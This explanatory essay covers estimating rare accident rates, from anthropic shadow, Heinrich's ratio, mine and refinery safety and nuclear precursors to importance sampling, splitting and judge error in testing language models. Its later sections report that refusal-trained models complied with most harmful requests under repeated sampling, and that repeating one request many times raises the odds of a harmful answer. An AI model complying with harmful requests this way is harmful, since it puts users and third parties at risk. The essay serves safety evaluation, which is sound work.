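The objection is strong for a new reactor with a new design, and the 2016 paper excludes such designs because they have too little operating experience. The objection is weaker for the world fleet, since many older reactors are still running. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), one of whom works at a Swiss nuclear plant, recommend using statistical experience alongside the engineers' estimates, and get more data from accidents that stopped short of a core melt. That seems sensible, because four core melts can show that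 an estimate was far too low for the world fleet but provide little information about any one plant.

### Records that only survivors keep

Some accidents destroy the organisation that would have recorded them. Suppose 1,000 small charter airlines start in the same year. Over the next decade 200 have a fatal crash, and 150 of those go out of business. A researcher who surveys the 850 that remain will find that 50 of them, or about 6%, have had a fatal crash, although the true share is 20%. She can avoid this error by starting from a list of all 1,000 airlines.

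Nobody can do this for disasters that would have killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the history of asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions therefore makes such disasters look too rare. If a disaster has probability P in some period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it, the chance that survivors will find one in their past is

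PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is one in 11. Out of 200 planets like Earth, a disaster would strike 100, and people would survive on ten of those. Of the 110 planets that still had people, only ten would have a disaster in their records, so the survivors would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the disaster, no planet that still had people would have one in its records, however high the risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates."

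Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this ignores what survival itself tells us. Suppose people have survived n periods with k eruptions. The probability of that history is proportional to

P^k (1 − P)^(n − k) Q^k

The last factor doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits best. The best estimate is k/n, the same as for the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses.

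Suppose there has been one eruption in 11 periods, and Q is again 0.1. Among planets that survive all 11 periods, this record is about four times as probable when P is one in two as when it is one in 11, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But a planet has a 39% chance of surviving that long at the lower risk and only a 0.14% chance at the higher one, so survival is about 280 times as probable at the lower risk. Together, the record and the planet's survival favour the lower risk by about 72 to one.

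The disagreement is over whether people can treat their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed the alternative. Thomas imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She would take Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that people on Earth have essentially the same evidence. He acknowledges that part of the argument depends on disputed views about how to reason from one's own existence.

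His argument seems right for a long record and a constant risk. The charter airlines are different because the researcher chose the survivors after the crashes. A passenger who picked one airline at the start and followed it for ten years could treat its survival as evidence of safety.

A record with no disasters can be weak evidence of safety because it is short. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the rule of three, those 81 years are consistent with a risk of up to 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear attack within 20 years would be slightly more than half.

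## Using near misses and minor accidents as evidence

Serious accidents are rare, so safety managers often count minor injuries and near misses too. A building firm might have one death in ten years but thirty cuts, sprains and broken fingers every year, so it can estimate its minor injury rate precisely much sooner than its death rate. The minor injury rate is evidence about deaths only if minor accidents share causes with fatal ones and the ratio between the two stays stable.

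Suppose a firm has 100 minor injuries, and similar firms have about one serious injury for every 30 minor ones. The firm should then expect about 3.3 serious injuries. If k is the number of minor injuries and r is the relative error in the ratio, the relative error of this estimate is

√(1/k + r²)

The count of 100 minor injuries has a relative error of only 10%. But if the ratio of minor to serious injuries typically differs by 50% from firm to firm, the total error is 51%, and recording more minor injuries cannot bring it below 50%. A count of four serious injuries has the same 50% error, so minor injuries alone cannot give the firm a more precise estimate of its serious injury rate than four serious injuries would.

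### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. For every major injury, he said, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones too.

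*Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives the counts behind Heinrich's 1:29:300 ratio as 1,666 major and 48,334 minor injuries in 550,000 accidents. Splitting 550,000 in that ratio gives 1,667 and 48,333. Real counts would hardly ever match a round ratio this closely, so someone probably calculated these from the ratio. Nobody can check this because Heinrich's files have since disappeared.

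Other ratios are very different. Britain recorded 207 major injuries for every death in the mid-1990s. A 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, which makes sense because a worker who climbs into a tank without enough oxygen is unlikely to escape with a minor injury.

The main criticism of this evidence is that minor and major injuries often have different causes. If a roofing firm buys everyone better gloves, it will have fewer cut hands and a lower injury rate, but its roofers will fall as often as before. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) discusses Bellamy's 2015 analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that minor incidents reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. For example, slips on a ladder are evidence about falls from ladders but not about explosions.

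### The study of recordable injuries

The total recordable incident rate combines all these hazards. Hallowell and colleagues tested whether the rate predicts future injuries or deaths, using monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. In the 2020 version of their paper, they describe the data as covering 17 years in the summary and 15 in the text.

The reported total exposure of 3.26 trillion worker-hours can't be right. It would take about 109 million people working full time for 15 years, more than half of all American workers. If the figure was meant to be 3.26 billion, the companies averaged about 11,000 workers each, which is plausible.

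The researchers tested how predictable the rate was by fitting several statistical models to each company's record and keeping the best one. They repeatedly fitted that model to part of the data and checked it against the rest, then used simulations to estimate how much of the result was chance. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they attribute 96% to 98% of the variation to chance. A company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate was a reasonable guide to its future rate.

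The 96% to 98% accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. Even if a model correctly estimates that a company should expect 100 injuries, the actual count will be exactly 100 only 4% of the time.

The share due to chance also depends on the size of the counts. If a company expects μ injuries in a period, and its true rate varies between periods by a relative amount c, chance accounts for

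1 / (1 + c²μ)

of the variance. With c at 20%, that is 96% for a company with one injury a month but only 20% for one with 100 a month. The researchers' figure therefore probably wouldn't hold for a very large company's yearly totals.

The paper also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths. It describes the test only as "effect measurements" and gives neither an estimate nor a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether there was no link or too few deaths to find one. Virginia's study of right turns had the same problem. American construction has roughly 10 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers. At that rate, 3.26 billion hours of work would include about 160 deaths, or an average of 16 per company.

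They advise firms not to use the rate to choose contractors or reward managers. The width of the confidence intervals is enough to justify this advice, even without either finding. A company needs 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

### Injuries and deaths in American mines

Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt* reviews the research on injury rates and finds strong evidence both that they predict deaths and that they don't. Much of the evidence that they do comes from American mines, which must report every injury that needs more than first aid, as well as certain near misses, such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment.

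Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They checked whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. Yorio and colleagues repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. The table gives odds ratios, where 1.10 means that one more event of that kind is associated with 10% higher odds of a fatal accident the following year.

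| One more event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no adjustment | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and other events | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13 (not significant) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

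Most of the effect in the first column comes from the size of the mine, because a mine with more workers has more injuries of every kind, including fatal ones. Adjusting for hours worked leaves much weaker links.

Only near misses were significant in both studies. The studies' apparent disagreement about which injuries matter may not be real. The intervals for disabling injuries, 1.05 to 1.82 and 0.83 to 1.54, overlap a great deal. The earlier study also adjusted each type of event for the other three, while the later one tested them separately.

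Even if real, a link of this size is little help in judging a single mine. In the later study, an average mine had about a 1 in 430 chance of a fatal accident each year, and ten extra near misses would raise that to about 1 in 320. A manager could hardly notice the difference at one mine, but it could help an inspector choose which of several thousand mines to visit.

Two differences may explain why the mining studies found a link and the construction study didn't. The later mining study covered 413 fatal accidents, probably far more than the construction companies had. The near misses that mines must report are serious events that could easily have killed someone, unlike most recordable injuries.

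Both mining studies also compared mines with one another without adjusting for the type of mine. Underground coal mines might have more minor injuries and more deaths per hour worked than gravel pits. Minor injuries would then predict deaths across all mines, even if halving minor injuries at a coal mine prevented no deaths. The construction study looked for a link between trends in injuries and trends in deaths, which is closer to what a manager wants to know.

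Counts of near misses and minor accidents also depend on how readily people report them. Yorio and colleagues found that near-miss reports at a mine rose by 67% in the year after a fatal accident, probably because people took near misses more seriously. They also cite research on airlines that linked more reported incidents to fewer deaths. A high count can mean that a workplace is dangerous or that people there report incidents honestly, and a bonus for low counts makes it even harder to tell which.

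### A low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid spilled out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

In its 2007 investigation report, the US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on the refinery's low personal injury rate as a sign of safety, and that this gave a false picture of how well the site controlled its dangerous processes. The board concluded, in a passage that Yorio and colleagues quote, that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event."

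Injuries at a refinery usually come from ladders, tools and wet floors. An explosion is more likely to come from a faulty level gauge or a badly designed vent, which may hurt nobody for years. Releases of flammable vapour are therefore better evidence of explosion risk than injury counts are. At one refinery, badly designed vent stacks released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004.

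Suppose each release had a one in ten chance of causing a deadly explosion. Eight releases over 11 years would then cause 0.8 explosions on average, with a 43% chance of none. If nobody was hurt, those 11 years would look like a success when measured by injuries alone.

### Scoring a nuclear precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied similar reasoning to reactors since 1979. Its analysts look for precursors, which are events in which some of the steps toward a serious accident occurred. They estimate the probability that each event would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

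In a hypothetical example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. The other works, and nothing else happens. To score the event, the analyst treats the storm and the generator's failure as certain, but gives everything that worked its usual chance of failing.

Suppose the second generator fails 3% of the time. Without it, the plant depends on a steam-driven pump, which fails 10% of the time. If the pump fails, the core is damaged unless the grid returns within an hour, and there is a 50% chance that it won't. If the pump works, its batteries last for several hours, and there is a 10% chance that the grid is still down when they run out. The score is

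0.03 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0042

This is a significant precursor, although the plant suffered no damage. If both generators had started and their failures were independent, the score would have been about 0.00013, or 33 times lower.

Shared causes of failure can change the score a great deal. If the first generator failed because of contaminated fuel and both generators used the same tank, the second might have had a 30% chance of failing instead of 3%. The score would then be 0.042. An analyst therefore has to find out why the first generator failed before scoring the event.

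The NRC also scores faults that workers discover before they cause an accident. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid in one place, down to the thin steel lining. The NRC estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added about 0.006 to the probability of core damage over a year. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, so the faults added as much risk as a normal reactor has in 120 years.

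Adding up the scores and dividing by reactor-years to get a core-damage rate can count the same risk twice. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, its only backup generator is broken 1% of the time, and core damage occurs if the power fails while the generator is broken. The true rate is one core-damage accident in 1,000 years. Scoring every power cut for the chance of a broken generator gives that rate, and so does scoring every broken generator for the chance of a power cut. Adding the two sets of scores gives two accidents in 1,000 years.

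Like other engineering estimates, the scores can also be far too low if the model leaves out a path to core damage. But the programme provides a steady supply of real events for checking the model, whereas four core melts are too few for that.

### From near collisions to crashes

Road engineers connect near misses with accidents by filming a junction and measuring how close vehicles come to hitting each other. A common measure is the time to collision, how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A time below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds counts as a conflict, and a time of zero is a crash.

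The engineers rarely film a crash, so they have to extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives a formula for this. Past a strict enough threshold, the amounts by which observations cross it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If the threshold is c seconds, the probability that a conflict becomes a crash is

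(1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here the scale σ (sigma) describes how far conflicts typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ (xi) describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−c/σ). If ξ is negative, conflicts cannot go beyond a certain limit, and the formula applies only up to it. Multiplying the probability by the number of conflicts a year gives the expected number of crashes a year.

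Suppose a junction has 2,000 conflicts a year, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a conflict is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 2 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 13 |

The answer depends heavily on the shape parameter, which is hard to estimate. With 100 conflicts, its standard error is about 0.09, so after a few weeks of filming an analyst could hardly tell a junction with no crashes from one with 13 a year.

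Songchitruksa and Tarko tested a related method in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006). They studied right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two vehicles' paths crossed and the other arriving there, and compared the estimated number of crashes with police records. At seven of the 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval for the real crash count.

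The result is encouraging because the method used no crash data, but accurate estimates would have fallen within nearly all of the intervals. The observation period was short, and Songchitruksa and Tarko calculated from simulations that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts.

More filming won't help if crashes and near misses have different causes. In most near misses, at least one driver sees the danger and brakes. If most of a junction's crashes involve drivers who were looking at their phones and never braked, the near misses of alert drivers will be weak evidence about those crashes. Researchers who extrapolate to rare outputs of language models have to make a similar assumption, that the rare outputs follow the same pattern as the more common ones.

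### Testing a proxy

A safety manager who wants to use near misses instead of deaths to measure safety should check that they predict deaths in data that nobody used to choose them. If she tries 20 useless measures on one set of accident records, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a statistically significant correlation with deaths at the 5% level. She could choose the best measure using data from half of the sites, then test it once on the other half.

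Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the number of working days lost to injuries. They tried various groupings and settled on 1 to 16 days, 17 to 100 days and more than 100, because the risk of a fatal accident was fairly stable within each group. After adjusting for hours worked, the odds of a fatal accident were 2.7 times as high for mines in the top group as for mines with no lost days. That figure may be too high, because they used the same data to choose the groups and to estimate the odds. The later mining study also isn't a fully independent check on the earlier one, because both cover the years 2006 to 2012. Data from 2013 onwards would make a better test.

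The proxy should also predict better than a simpler measure. In both mining studies, the number of hours worked was a strong predictor of fatal accidents. A count of minor injuries is useful only if it improves on predictions made from hours worked alone.

New measures need the same test. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes counting hazards instead of injuries. An observer lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, about as much as a 77-kilogram worker gains by falling two metres. The score is the share of those hazards with a safeguard that would still work if somebody made a mistake. In the paper's example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe has such safeguards against five of nine hazards, a score of 56%.

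The measure is plausibly linked to deaths, since hazards with that much energy are the most likely to kill. Observers can also collect scores every day. To test the measure, several firms could divide their sites into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and compare serious accidents over the following years. If the low-scoring sites really had twice the accident rate and both groups worked the same number of hours, the firms would need about 70 serious accidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few building firms have that many, so they would have to pool their records before relying on the score.

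## Making rare failures appear more often in tests

Near misses come from ordinary work, so a safety manager has to wait for them. Engineers who test a system in a simulator can instead change the conditions to make it fail more often, then correct the estimated failure rate for the change. The same approach works for a language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates.

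### The cost of plain sampling

The direct way to estimate a failure probability p is to run the system n times and count the failures. The expected count is np and the relative error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, observing that many takes 100 million runs. For a failure probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that about 100 billion runs are needed.

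A failure that occurs once in a million answers is hard to find in testing but can be common in use. A developer who tested 100,000 answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure quoted in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, the same failure rate would produce about 2,500 failures a day.

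Published tests are often smaller than that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be one in 930, which would mean more than 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

Asking a model a question only once can also hide how it behaves when people ask repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the models gave 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

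### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure a weight to undo the change. If a particular run x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability after n test runs is

(1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum covers only the runs that failed. A run that the test makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is right on average.

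Suppose a simulated driverless car follows other cars, and the car in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000. The driverless car crashes in 2% of those encounters and never otherwise, so its true crash probability is two in a million. The engineers change the simulator so that the car in front brakes hard half the time. In 10,000 encounters they should see about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 50 million encounters to achieve the same relative error.

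Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did something similar on a larger scale in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated drivers around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and reweighted the resulting crashes. The estimated crash rates matched those from ordinary simulation, and the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. RAND calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce that to 8.8 million. But these would be simulated miles, and the match with ordinary simulation doesn't show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

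### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages. If every failure has to pass through stages 1 to K in order, its probability is

P = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(K given K − 1)

A simulated car crash might be divided into stages, with the car first coming within 50 metres of another car, then within 30, and so on down to contact. If there are six stages, and a tenth of the runs that start each stage complete it, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

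The engineer starts with 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 or so that reach the first stage. She copies these until she has 1,000 again, lets each copy continue with fresh random events, and does the same at every stage. If the runs were independent, each stage would add a relative error of about 9.5%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total over six stages would be about 23%. The whole test takes 6,000 part-runs, compared with 18 million full runs for plain sampling. The real error is larger, because copies of the same run share a history.

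Liu and colleagues used a version of splitting to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces a toxic one. They paused the stories at intervals, grouped those that seemed about equally likely to turn toxic, and continued about the same number of copies from each group. The copies share their group's weight. For example, each of 100 half-written stories would have a weight of 0.01. If one looked dangerous and was replaced by 50 copies, each copy would have a weight of 0.0002, and if five of them turned toxic, they would add 0.001 to the estimate.

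The average of many such estimates is correct however the tester groups the stories, but a bad grouping makes individual estimates almost useless. With random groups, 91% of estimates were zero. Grouping is hard because a toxic story may start out looking like any other. Liu and colleagues got better results by grouping early drafts by the model's internal activity and later ones by a toxicity score, but by their calculation, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling on this task.

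### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A company that tests a model with 1,000 prompts may want to know how it will respond to the worst of the 100,000 that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, early 2025) proposes extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the test. Each prompt has a probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be measured even if no answer in the test was harmful.

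Suppose one prompt in n has a failure probability of at least p. Extreme value theory, which traffic engineers use to get from conflicts to crashes, suggests that for the riskiest prompts

−log p = A × n^(−b)

where A and b are constants to be fitted. In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, one in ten has a failure probability of at least 10^(−8), and the worst has 10^(−4). The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 while n has grown a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, it will halve again by the time n reaches 100,000, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should fail once in 100 attempts.

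The forecast is sensitive to luck in the test. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had happened to fail once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, the same calculation would give 7.5% instead of 1%. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to only the ten riskiest prompts and acknowledge this weakness.

The researchers tested the method on two then-current Claude models and their base models, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities, so they could measure very small probabilities without waiting for a failure. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real worst case 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted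 a bell curve to the values from all the sampled prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Developers can therefore use the method as a warning that a problem is likely to appear, but a single forecast isn't enough to decide whether a model is safe to release.

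The worst prompt isn't the only concern, since small risks add up. If prompt i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each fail once in a million attempts, this is 9.5%.

### The work on language models since 2024

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a simple version of the problem, which is how often a random input makes a small model output one particular token. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the input is random, and the probability describes a whole population of prompts. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes problems with the two main approaches. Searching for inputs that trigger the token often found none, which gave an estimate of zero.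 The other approach split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent, so that 1,000 inputs yielded a million combinations. The parts weren't independent, and the estimates for rare tokens tended to be too high.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activity instead. Their method usually does better than the older one when an estimate ten times too low is as bad as one ten times too high. When low estimates are much worse, the older method can do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also designed a scoring rule that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero. Logarithmic scores can't do this, although a false zero may be the most dangerous result.

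Most of the other 2026 work fixes one prompt and estimates how often the model's random choices lead to failure. The failures usually come from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activity, while Yang and colleagues adjust its weights, the numbers learned in training. Both then apply importance sampling.

Reichherzer and colleagues start from two versions of a model, one of them trained further to write secure code. They exaggerate the difference between the two in the unsafe direction until failures are common, then extrapolate back. If the log of the failure rate follows a straight line with slope s, the rate at a distance d back along the path is

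P(target) = P(exaggerated) × e^(−sd)

In their first example, the exaggerated model gave 124 insecure answers out of 1,024, or 12%. The secure model is 5.5 steps away, so if each step divided the rate by five, it would fail about once in 58,000 answers. If each step divided it by four, the secure model's failure rate would be 3.4 times as high. They estimate the slope from the same 124 failures by averaging how quickly the probability of each one changes along the path.

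In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and is more likely to keep the new version if it is harder to read. It then corrects for this preference. The method found much rarer stories than 4.2 million direct samples did, but no independent check confirms the estimates for the rarest ones. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of those estimates changed by nearly 100%.

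| Work | What is fixed | Smallest probability | Check | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | One prompt at a time | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 direct samples | Similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Liu and colleagues | One prompt at a time | About 1 in 80,000 | 1.05 million direct samples | Single estimates typically off by more than their own size |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | One prompt at a time | A few in 100,000 | Direct counts of at least five failures | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
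| Dorman and colleagues | One prompt at a time | Beyond the reach of direct sampling | 4.2 million direct samples | Unknown for the rarest stories |
| Yang and colleagues | One prompt at a time | About 1 in a billion | Calculation from token probabilities | For a typical rare event, 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 |
| Parulekar and Liu | A population of prompts | About 1 in a billion | Reference values for small models | Depends on the penalty for low estimates |

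The checks differ greatly in strength. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 should appear once, on average, in 10,000 direct samples. The exact 95% confidence limits for a count of one run from 0.03 to 5.57, so agreement with such a count is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Liu and colleagues report that one version of their method came within 1% of the reference value, but that value rests on about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%. The 1% is also the error of the average of 40 estimates, and a typical single estimate was off by about 170%.

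Yang and colleagues ran the best check, using events whose probability they could calculate almost exactly, such as the appearance of one particular word. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model assigns a probability to that word, even if it then chooses another. They added up these probabilities until the word first appeared, then averaged the totals over many answers to get the word's chance of appearing at all. The error in this reference value was only about 1% for the rarest events in the main test.

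For events in 50-token answers with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to estimate that probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the altered model took another 38,400 samples, but with all computing included, the method still used about 950 times less computing than plain sampling. It used about 60 times more for a sequence of three ordinary words with a probability of 0.26%, so it is worthwhile only when failures are very rare.

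Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on some of their own events, with somewhat more computing than their own method used. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. But the events in this comparison were harmless words in short texts from small models. A dangerous action by an AI agent is much harder to define, and nobody can calculate its probability in the same way.

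### Confident estimates that are too low

Suppose the simulated car has another weakness. In one encounter out of 100,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car hits half of these pedestrians. That adds five crashes per million encounters, so the true crash rate is seven per million instead of two. The engineers don't know about this weakness, so their test makes hard braking more common but leaves these pedestrians just as rare.

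In 10,000 encounters, the testers will probably see no pedestrians hit. They will report about two crashes per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4, and their data will contain no evidence that the true rate is three times higher.

About once in 40 such tests, the car hits a pedestrian in an encounter without hard braking. These encounters are half as common in the test as in ordinary driving, so this crash has a weight of 2, compared with 0.0002 for the others. It alone raises the estimate from two per million to about 200. The average over many tests is still seven per million, as expected in theory, but almost every individual test gives an answer far too low or far too high.

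The problem of a few large weights is easy to detect. If the weights are w, the effective number of failures is

(Σw)² / Σw²

For 100 braking crashes with equal weights, the formula gives 100. After the pedestrian crash, the result falls to about one, so the engineers would know that the estimate depends on a single event. But if no pedestrian crash occurs, the result stays at a reassuring 100. Yang and colleagues warn that their own method has this limitation, because the observed weights can't reveal failures that the test never produced.

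Both problems appeared when Reichherzer and colleagues moved from one-line answers to longer programs, which can be insecure in several ways. On one task, direct sampling had found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times lower, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 2% of the direct rate. The exaggerated model's failures included none of the insecure programs that direct sampling had found. On another task, a single heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high.

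Using two methods on the same data can expose a missed failure. For the first task, extrapolating along the straight line gave 1.3 times the direct count, so the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 100. An auditor who saw this gap would know that something was wrong. But on the rarest of these tasks, both methods' estimates were too low, by factors of about 8 and 24, so rough agreement between two estimates doesn't prove that either is right. It is safer to use several altered models that fail in different ways, and to spend part of the budget on plain sampling.

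Changing the definition of a failure can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues first estimated how often a story passed a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. Two methods that had concentrated on the most toxic stories gave estimates about 60% too low. Their splitting method drew all its text from the original model, so its old samples remained usable, and its average estimates were within about 15% of the direct figures. A tester whose method concentrates on one kind of failure should settle the definition before the test, or draw new samples if the definition widens.

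### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Nobody can read millions of answers, so another program usually decides which ones are harmful. Suppose the true failure probability is p, the judge catches a share s of real failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers. The flagged rate is then

ps + (1 − p)f

If the model fails once in a million answers, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the judge will flag about 101 answers per million. That is about a hundred times the true failure rate, and eliminating every real failure would lower it only to about 100 per million.

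Importance sampling doesn't remove the error that arises when a judge wrongly flags harmless answers. A harmless answer that is about as common in the test as in ordinary use has a weight near 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by about one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times a true failure rate of one in a million.

Comparing the estimate with plain sampling won't reveal the mistake either if the same judge labels both. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which tested the sampling method but not the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, so false alarms alone could produce figures like the 74% for Llama.

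False alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74 percentage points. The same judge flagged at least one answer for only 18% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were spread evenly over requests, they would occur in at most about one in 50,000 answers and account for at most 18 of the 74 points. But a judge may make more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's, so somebody still needs to read the flagged answers.

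In the example with 101 flags per million answers, about one flag in 110 would be genuine, and a person reading a few dozen of them would quickly notice that most were false. Failures that the judge misses are harder to find because they are among the unflagged answers. Testing the judge on known failures gives an estimate of the share it misses. If it misses half of them, the estimated failure rate should roughly double, assuming the known failures resemble the real ones.

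Proving in advance that a judge is good enough can be as hard as the original problem. By the rule of three, showing that it wrongly flags fewer than one in a million harmless answers requires testing it on 3 million of them without a false alarm. Where possible, it is better to define failures that a program can check exactly. Reichherzer and colleagues could do this because they studied computer code, which they checked with a parser or by running tests.

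### When the test prompts differ from real ones

An accurate failure probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to how often other prompts fail. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Suppose 99% of users word a question in a way that fails once in a million attempts, and 1% use a wording that fails once in 1,000. The overall rate is about 11 failures per million attempts, but a developer who had tested only the common wording would expect one per million.

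Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a trial release could help developers meet this condition, but people's questions change over time. Their forecasts also don't cover people who learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Even repeating the same request can turn a small probability into a large one. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a program that sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

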